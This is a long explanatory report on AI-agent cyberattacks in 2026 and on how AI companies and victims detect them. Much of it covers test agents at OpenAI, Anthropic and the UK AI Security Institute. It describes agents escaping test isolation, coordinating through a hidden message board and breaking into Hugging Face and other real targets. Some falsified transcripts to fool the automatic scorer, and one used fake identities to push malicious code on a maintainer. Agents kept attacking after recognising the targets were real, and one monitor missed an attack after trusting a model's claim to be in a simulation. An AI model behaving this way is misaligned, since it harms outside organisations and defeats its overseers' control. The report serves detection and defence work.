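Attackers now use AI agents against real organisations, and the agents tend to leave plenty of evidence. That evidence hasn't reliably protected the targets, because some attacks are over within minutes. AI companies can read what an attacker asks a model to do, sometimes across dozens of targets, and close the account, but some operations ran for weeks before that happened.

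### An attack that ran by itself

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers had still not seen one by September. By November they had seen such a system, called exploit_agent, which is described in that month's edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on the misuse of AI. It looked for weaknesses in popular web software and attacked them without waiting for a person's approval.

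The researchers found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed to the internet. Russian-language comments in its files suggested who might have set it up. The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operators had evidently broken into some organisations. They seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many attacks had succeeded (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

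People still had to set up the "fully automated" system and connect it to AI models. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the attackers had automated finding a weakness, writing code to attack it and using that code to get in. The server also held separate tools for the later stages of an attack.

Google found that these systems gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces even when they succeeded (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Some of the attack code they wrote did not work. Google expects the systems to improve and become harder to detect.

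A second security company, Palo Alto Networks, found something similar. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by the company's research arm, Unit 42, in which the attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Both companies could study only campaigns that left enough evidence to track, so their findings don't show that all AI agents leave detectable traces.

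### Three servers in 13 minutes

On 1 December 2026, Microsoft described an attack on an unnamed internet service provider. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) presents it as an example of AI speeding up a break-in. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the attackers were reading customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers, and within 13 minutes they had planted malicious software on three more servers (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

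The attackers collected data, spread to other machines and set up communications at the same time. They failed repeatedly, but after each failure they changed something and tried again. When the victim's network blocked one line of communication, they built another within minutes. This is close to the earlier calculation's assumption of free retries, because each failure delayed the attackers very little.

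Microsoft linked the attack to AI because the hacked machines were communicating with a server that ran an AI platform built for authorised security testing. Microsoft could not tell how the AI and its operator had divided the work, so the 13 minutes measure an attack that used AI in some way, not what an agent can do alone.

ThreatBook, the security company that owns the platform, discontinued it in late November because criminals were abusing it. But the attackers had already replaced it on their server with a modified version of another tool. Withdrawing a free tool also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

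### Five confirmed cases in Switzerland

Switzerland's cybersecurity agency announced in late November that it had confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. Four had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. The attackers got into two of these but caused no major disruption. The agency did not name the victims, and nobody knows who the attackers were.

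The attackers' success in four of the five reported cases does not mean that 80% of such attacks succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Two days earlier, the agency had said that the attackers succeeded in every case it knew of, and it did not explain the change.

The Swiss agency warned that agents switch methods when defences respond, which leaves companies much less time to detect them. Italy's national response team had seen agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which caused downtime on internet-facing services.

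The Italian team also found that each of an agent's actions can look like ordinary traffic. The attack as a whole can still leave the noisy traces Google described, because hundreds of actions in an unusual order within a few minutes stand out even if a single login does not. Defenders who judge events one at a time could miss an attack that would be obvious from the whole record.

Most of these attacks relied on old weaknesses. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, told reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. The NCSC's list of causes included missing passwords and badly configured systems. Organisations can fix such problems without having to detect attackers or respond within minutes. Fixing them lowers p, the chance that a step works in the earlier calculation.

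### When noticing comes too late

A noisy attack can succeed if it finishes before anybody responds. In the earlier calculation, d is zero for an attack that everybody notices an hour after it ends.

A simple model roughly shows how fast defenders would need to be. In this model, they have the same chance of stopping an attack in every minute it lasts. Their speed is the time they would need to stop half of all attacks, if the attacks went on long enough. The table compares a 13-minute attack with a six-hour one.

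| Time defenders need to stop half of all attacks | Chance of stopping a 13-minute attack | Chance of stopping a six-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | less than 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 day | 0.6% | 16% |
| 1 hour | 14% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 59% | almost 100% |

The median time to detect an intruder was 14 days in 2025, according to Mandiant. Cutting that to one day would be a large improvement by ordinary standards but would make almost no difference against a 13-minute attack. Defenders who respond within an hour would stop nearly all six-hour attacks but still miss most 13-minute ones. Software would have to block those faster attacks without waiting for a person, and it would sometimes block honest users too.

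The model is pessimistic in one way, because attackers often scan a target before they break in, and defenders may notice the scan. Late detection also helps, because a company that discovers a theft an hour afterwards can still change its passwords, warn its customers and shut the attackers out before they do more damage.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used an AI agent to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. An expert quoted in the article expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

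Speed is less useful to a spy, who wants to stay in a network for months. A burst of suspicious activity on the first day could ruin the operation. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that government-backed groups kept an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI lowered costs for smaller criminal groups. Current AI agents seem best suited to attackers who don't mind being discovered once they have what they want.

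### How AI companies look for misuse

Provider monitoring usually starts with classifiers, which can block an exchange immediately or flag the account for review. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's most capable models have such safeguards, which detect and block some of the activities it has seen attackers attempt.

A single exchange is rarely enough to prove misuse, so investigators look at all of the account's activity. Stolen data, a list of unrelated targets or a message demanding payment can show what the user is doing. The company can then ban the account, look for other accounts run by the same people, and adjust its classifiers to recognise similar behaviour.

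Banning an account may not achieve much on its own, because an attacker who can open another loses only some time. Sharing intelligence can do more. Anthropic passes some of what it learns to authorities, other companies and victims, who may be able to fix the weakness, shut down the attackers' servers or make arrests. Google says it also takes steps to disrupt malicious activity on its services.

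AI companies have a major advantage over victims because they can see many attacks in one place. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one group that targeted more than 20 organisations and another that targeted about 50. Each victim could see only what happened on its own network, but Anthropic could see that each group's attacks were connected and could sometimes identify targets the attackers had not yet reached.

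### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign on its service, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

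Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. Over about ten days, the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It published its findings in November.

Claude's errors limited the attackers. It sometimes exaggerated its findings or made things up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

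The obstacle has become smaller since then. Later models have completed whole simulated attacks reliably, and no person checked each result in Google's November case. Errors still occur, as the failed attack code in that case shows, but an agent can test its own code and try again. A false claim to have stolen a password matters little if the attacker's software finds within seconds that the password doesn't work.

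Anthropic's discovery shows that a provider can catch a capable, well-resourced group, but not how often that happens. The published account doesn't give how long each victim's break-in went undetected, so outsiders can't tell how many break-ins a faster response would have prevented.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis.

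Two-thirds of the users (560) used Claude to prepare an attack, for example by writing malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Over the year, however, their use of AI shifted from getting into networks towards working inside them.

This shift affects how an AI company can respond. A person who asks for a piece of software in advance may be a legitimate security tester, but the company has some time to find out. Commands running inside a victim's network are better evidence of a crime, but by then the attack has begun and the company may have only minutes to stop it.

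Anthropic also used its own scoring system to rate how dangerous each user was. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Part of the increase could come from changes in whom Anthropic caught or which accounts had enough detail to study.

The study found that some traditional signs of a skilled attacker no longer work well. The least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. By this measure the espionage group of 2025 looked like many medium-risk users, although Anthropic's scoring system gave it the maximum of 100. It stood out because it had built a system that let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Monitoring that counts suspicious requests could therefore underestimate the most dangerous users.

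### How long operations ran before disruption

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical. The people behind them include suspected government spies, criminals who steal data for ransom and a single political activist.

The report gives durations for two operations, both of which used access to Claude stolen from paying customers. Criminals used a victim's access for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The activist, who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access.

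These figures only approximate detection lag, because the report doesn't include when Anthropic first noticed anything suspicious. They suggest that provider monitoring can be slow when an attacker appears to be an established customer. The real customer may notice first, from the bill. Matthews reports that some victims of this kind of theft faced more than $100,000 in charges in one day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million in total.

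Individual break-ins were much faster. One criminal group, which Anthropic links to the data thieves ShinyHunters, stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first getting access. In another case, the group gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An affiliate collected login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

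If an account is active for three weeks and each break-in takes a few hours, a ban at the end comes too late for most of the victims, though it still protects those the attackers would have reached next. Monitoring by the AI provider at this speed can cut a series of attacks short, but each target has to rely mainly on its own systems for defence.

Detection also disrupted some attackers less than it used to. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used AI to replace its malicious software when security products recognised it, so the group could carry on without the setback that defenders have long relied on to slow attackers down.

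Monitoring and other restrictions blocked some plans completely. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its main goal was to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes and all failed, although it stole other access from customers.

None of the cyber cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic points to these models' stronger safeguards, which probably explain part of this. Attackers may also have found cheaper models good enough, or used Fable or Mythos without Anthropic noticing.

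### Biological misuse

Anthropic says it disrupted seven kinds of harmful activity in the same period, including biological misuse. The cases it selected involved older or less powerful models than Fable and Mythos. So AI companies do encounter what they regard as biological misuse on their services, and it is not only a hypothetical risk.

A disrupted account is weak evidence of how close anyone came to making a weapon. It shows what a person asked for, but the person might have lacked the skill, the materials or any serious intention to go further. Stopping someone early also means nobody finds out whether the plan would have worked. Because Anthropic selected its cases, they can't be used to estimate how many people try.

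AI companies have more time to stop a biological attack than a cyberattack, because laboratory work takes weeks or months. A company that needs three weeks to investigate an account could still act before anyone is harmed. But the company can't see what happens in the laboratory. A cyberattacker's AI agent reports stolen files and successful logins, while a biological attacker may ask a few questions that look like a student's and do everything else offline. Investigators would then have much less evidence, and would need suppliers or police to tell them whether the person had bought anything suspicious.

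### Attacks missing from the counts

Every number in these reports comes from attacks that somebody detected. The May edition of Google's tracker drew on Mandiant's investigations, observed use of Google's Gemini models and the company's research. It could therefore miss an attack if the victim never called Mandiant, the attacker used another company's model and no researcher found the evidence.

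Undetected attacks probably differ from detected ones. Google found exploit_agent because somebody left a server open, and some of the criminals in Anthropic's report exposed their own servers and passwords. Careful attackers make fewer such mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 careless people and 200 careful ones misuse a model, and that the company running it catches and bans 80% of the careless and 10% of the careful. Careful attackers would be 17% of the people misusing the model but only 2.4% of those banned (20 of 820), so anyone who studied only the banned accounts would think nearly all attackers were careless.

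These numbers are invented, but they show why the noisy traces in known cases are weak evidence about unknown ones. Even if many quiet agents existed, we would expect all the detected agents to be noisy.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. More attacks, better detection or both could explain the rise. The count also doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

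Matching the records of AI companies and victims could help estimate the total number of AI-assisted attacks, including those that neither group detected. Ecologists estimate an animal population in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. If AI companies found 100 attacks and victims separately found 50, with ten on both lists, this method would suggest a total of about 500. The true figure would probably be higher, because careless attackers are more likely to appear on both lists. No one appears to have published such an estimate for AI-assisted attacks, perhaps because companies and victims seldom share enough detail to match their cases.

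Tests could fill another part of the gap. StealthBench, from July 2026, is an attempt to measure how noticeable AI agents are.

### Models that no provider watches

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no account for an AI company to investigate or ban. Exploit_agent could use both privately run models and AI companies' services, so an AI company would have seen at most part of what it did.

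The earlier calculation shows how losing an AI company's monitoring could help an attacker who has 20 steps to complete, succeeds on 95% of attempts and can retry freely. If the AI company and the victim each have a 1% chance of noticing and stopping any attempt, the plan succeeds about 66% of the time. Without the AI company's monitoring, it succeeds 81% of the time. These percentages are only illustrations, and a company that takes three weeks to respond to a three-hour attack adds almost nothing to d, the chance that an attempt is noticed and stopped.

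Attackers who use open models to avoid monitoring get less capable models, because the best open model in AISI's July tests was four to seven months behind closed ones. An attacker who is willing to wait can therefore expect to get an unmonitored model with abilities like those of today's closed models. Defenders can use those months to fix weaknesses if they know what the closed models can do.

A developer can't monitor an open model after release, but it can change what the model learns beforehand. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files it made public in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

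Removing the material raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming and reasoning ability, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful. People who have the model's files can also train it further, which may restore some of the missing knowledge.

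The effect on a real attack would depend on whether the attacker could retry. If the two scores were the chances of completing each step of a 20-step plan, and the victim noticed and stopped 2% of attempts, Moonshot's change would cut the chance of success from 9% to 1% with one try per step. If the attacker could retry freely, the chance would fall only from 64% to 61%. A test score is not the chance of completing a step in a real attack. Still, the comparison suggests that removing training material helps most where retrying is hard, and in computer attacks it is often easy.

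## Test agents that acted without permission in 2026, and how long it took to notice

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked real organisations and people, and the testers took between three days and more than six months to find out. They took this long even though organisations should find it much easier to monitor their own test agents than AI companies find it to monitor attackers who run models privately.

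All of these agents had hacking tasks and ran without the usual cyber filters. None of the investigations found an agent planning mass harm. The cases are still useful evidence about covert plans, because the records show both when the agents acted and when people noticed. Investigators rarely know both dates for an outside attacker.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 July (internet access), 11 July (break-in at Hugging Face) | January for one incident, April for the earliest of three others | 25 July |
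| First alarm at the tester | 19 July, after alarms on 27 June and 5 July about earlier activity | None | 28 July |
| Recognition by the tester | 20 July | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | 28 July |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | Anthropic, by searching old records | AISI's security team and, separately, a software maintainer |
| What stopped it | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI began ending the tests on 19 July | Nobody at Anthropic stepped in, and one agent stopped by itself | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended the tests |
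| Detection lag at the tester | 9 days from the break-in | 3 to 4 months for the April case, 6 to 8 months for the January one | About 3 days |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not plan to release. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could all fetch software from the same internal server. They found ways to use that server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

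METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were trying to get it to accept an answer they had got by cheating.

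Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway to help the group. This is some evidence that many copies of a model can coordinate without a person arranging it, an assumption in some of the takeover arguments described earlier. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so other models might be less inclined to do this.

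According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Early on 11 July they took the first data from Hugging Face's systems, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. They went from controlling one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of computers in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

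OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems and a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity there. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have discovered the attack later if the agents had not also acted on its own systems.

Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

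On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence. For days, each company had known part of what had happened. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model and closely related models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

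### The alarms that came earlier

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before 19 July. Agents in training had been leaving notes for each other since 12 May, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through the shared server. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

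On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later, the agents were so active that the server crashed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The staff took it offline, rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses fixed, and reported the main flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

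The mistake of 27 June is easier to understand because signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. Once the staff knew where the scanning came from, they had a plausible innocent explanation for it. Officials in Tokyo made a similar mistake in 1993, when they treated the smell from Aum Shinrikyo's building as a nuisance.

An internal team saw the message board in May, and the staff on call saw it in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board, or why the agents' messages mattered, when they fixed the server in early July.

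The time to detection therefore depends on who has to notice. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after the break-in. OpenAI recognised its part in the break-in nine days after it happened, 12 days after the agents had regained internet access and 55 days after they had first obtained it. An employee had noticed the forbidden access almost at once, but nobody stopped the agents as a result. Neither that sighting in May nor the alert of 27 June would count towards d, the chance of being noticed and stopped in the earlier calculation.

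The number of agents both helped and hindered detection. In early July, their combined activity crashed the server and raised an alarm. The following week, more than 70,000 messages and files passed through the rebuilt server. OpenAI did not discover the attack from this traffic, although anyone who looked could have read most of the messages.

### What outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood's account is unusually detailed because OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. But most of the transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent did, so together they recorded only a little over 90% of that activity.

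Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators saw no sign of a larger deception but could not rule one out, since a successful one might leave no sign.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

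OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's response, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. No outsider has therefore confirmed OpenAI's dates and explanations for the missed alarms, though they are fairly credible because they reflect badly on the company.

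Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in the investigation, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they falsified records, they were usually trying to fool the automatic scorer. This means the attack that OpenAI took nine days to recognise came from agents making little effort to hide from its staff. Agents that try to hide could take longer to detect, although a company might also watch its agents more closely outside a test.

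### Anthropic's search through old records

Anthropic had no alarm to alert it to its incidents. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

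In each incident, the agent was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open without either company knowing.

Four of the six runs attacked the same real company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, collected login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but continued the attack.

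In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that checks such software for malicious code, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. The removal did not alert Anthropic to what its agent was doing.

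In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise, and stopped. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

Hugging Face noticed much sooner than Mandiant's 14-day median. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks, and some of Anthropic's victims might never have known if it had not told them.

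The first search also missed an incident. The AI agents used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set from tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering records for METR. The transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents as serious as these.

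Good records let investigators discover an attack months later, but only if somebody decides to search them. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own role, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the breach, the other discoveries might have come much later.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the agents arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. In September, it took a different view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thought that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their tasks. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

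The strongest evidence came from experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model partway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw individual results from the incident without the context were much more likely to write that the systems looked real.

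The remedy depends on the explanation. If an open internet connection was the whole problem, closing it would be enough. If the models were also reckless, testers would have to watch what the agents did even in a well-sealed test, since OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it wants models to behave well when other protections fail.

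### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its own test agents had attacked a real company. AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and later admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

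The test included 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

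We can't estimate from these percentages how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the tests used only one pair of networks and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. Anthropic's much lower figure, six runs out of 141,006, isn't comparable, because most of those runs probably never gave the model a chance to reach outside systems.

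In the most serious run, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI, somebody publicly challenged the code while the agent was still working, so at least one outsider was suspicious before AISI shut the test down.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began checking the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, although OpenAI faced a larger and more complicated break-in.

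AISI responded within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days because nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. General network monitoring caught one side effect of the attack. An agent whose traffic stood out less might have continued until the test ended or somebody outside complained.

AISI also began checking its older tests for behaviour it might have missed. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It was sharing material from the July incident with METR for an independent review.

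### Agents with nowhere to go

In most of these cases, an agent went outside its task after failing to complete it as intended. No model had ever solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898), but such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Several of Anthropic's agents could not reach their practice targets. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without exceeding the intended limits.

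Some of AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks were not the only cause. At OpenAI, agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to work longer.

This suggests an easy way for testers to decide which agents to check first. An agent that has spent hours on a task nobody has ever solved deserves more attention than one making steady progress. This warning sign would be less useful for detecting a covert plan, because an agent secretly pursuing harm might complete its official task without difficulty.

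### The October follow-ups

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack on the software project in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

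With about four additions, the model's output described the attack as harmful and outside the task more often than not. But when the researchers let the model continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested six other models in the same way. Five of them, two from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also wrote more often that it might be being tested, which may partly explain its better record.

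This makes asking a model what it would do a poor substitute for watching what it does. A model could tell a company that it would not attack a stranger's software project, then attack one during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult jobs, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

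Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 was more likely than the other models to give bad reasons for thinking its target was fictional. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files.

The targets in these experiments were simulated, so a model that said so was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because in July Mythos 5 had said that a real person was simulated.

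Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

Anthropic had earlier tested newer models on a recreation of the incident with the public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a tester running dozens of agents on a similar task could still expect some to attack.

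### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that the safeguards on their public products would have caught these agents. OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the test's hacking tasks as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, giving agents the instructions and tools used in OpenAI's public coding product cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript OpenAI tested.

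METR did not investigate these claims, but thought it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is plausible, since companies design such filters to stop hacking and the agents were openly hacking. It is less reassuring for agents doing ordinary work, whose actions might not trigger the filters until late in an attack.

In July, Anthropic also said that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. By September it had tested this on its three original incidents and reported that the results varied by safeguard. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the system that blocks dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the agent's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

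Both companies ran these checks after the incidents, and some of the monitors were new or improved. The checks used attacks the companies already knew about, which are much easier to catch than new ones. As with DNA screening, too many false alarms could also lead staff to dismiss real ones.

The safeguards also don't cover every use of these models. iTnews reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, without the filters built into Fable 5, to invited organisations for defensive security work. Companies also run unreleased models internally, as OpenAI was doing. An agent in either setting may have more freedom than one in a public product, so good safeguards on public products don't rule out a similar incident elsewhere.

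OpenAI says that the monitoring it has introduced since July would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The system should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, knowing that the scanning of 27 June came from a test would not have been enough reason to let the test continue.

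If people followed the rule, an agent would be paused about an hour after it was detected. That would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to spread beyond their first foothold. It would have been too slow in the case Microsoft described, where an attack on an internet provider reached three more servers within 13 minutes.

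## A model's written reasoning as a source of warning

OpenAI's new monitoring relies heavily on its agents' chain of thought, or written reasoning. In July 2026 the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so anyone reading along could have seen the attack coming. This kind of warning works only if the model needs to write in order to work out a harmful plan and the writing reflects what the model is really doing. Tests published in September 2026 suggest that both conditions hold less well for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

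### Why a model may need to write a plan down

A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation. This limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it writes a token. For a longer problem, it can write down an intermediate result and build on it, much as a person does long division on paper. Anyone who can see the text can read those results.

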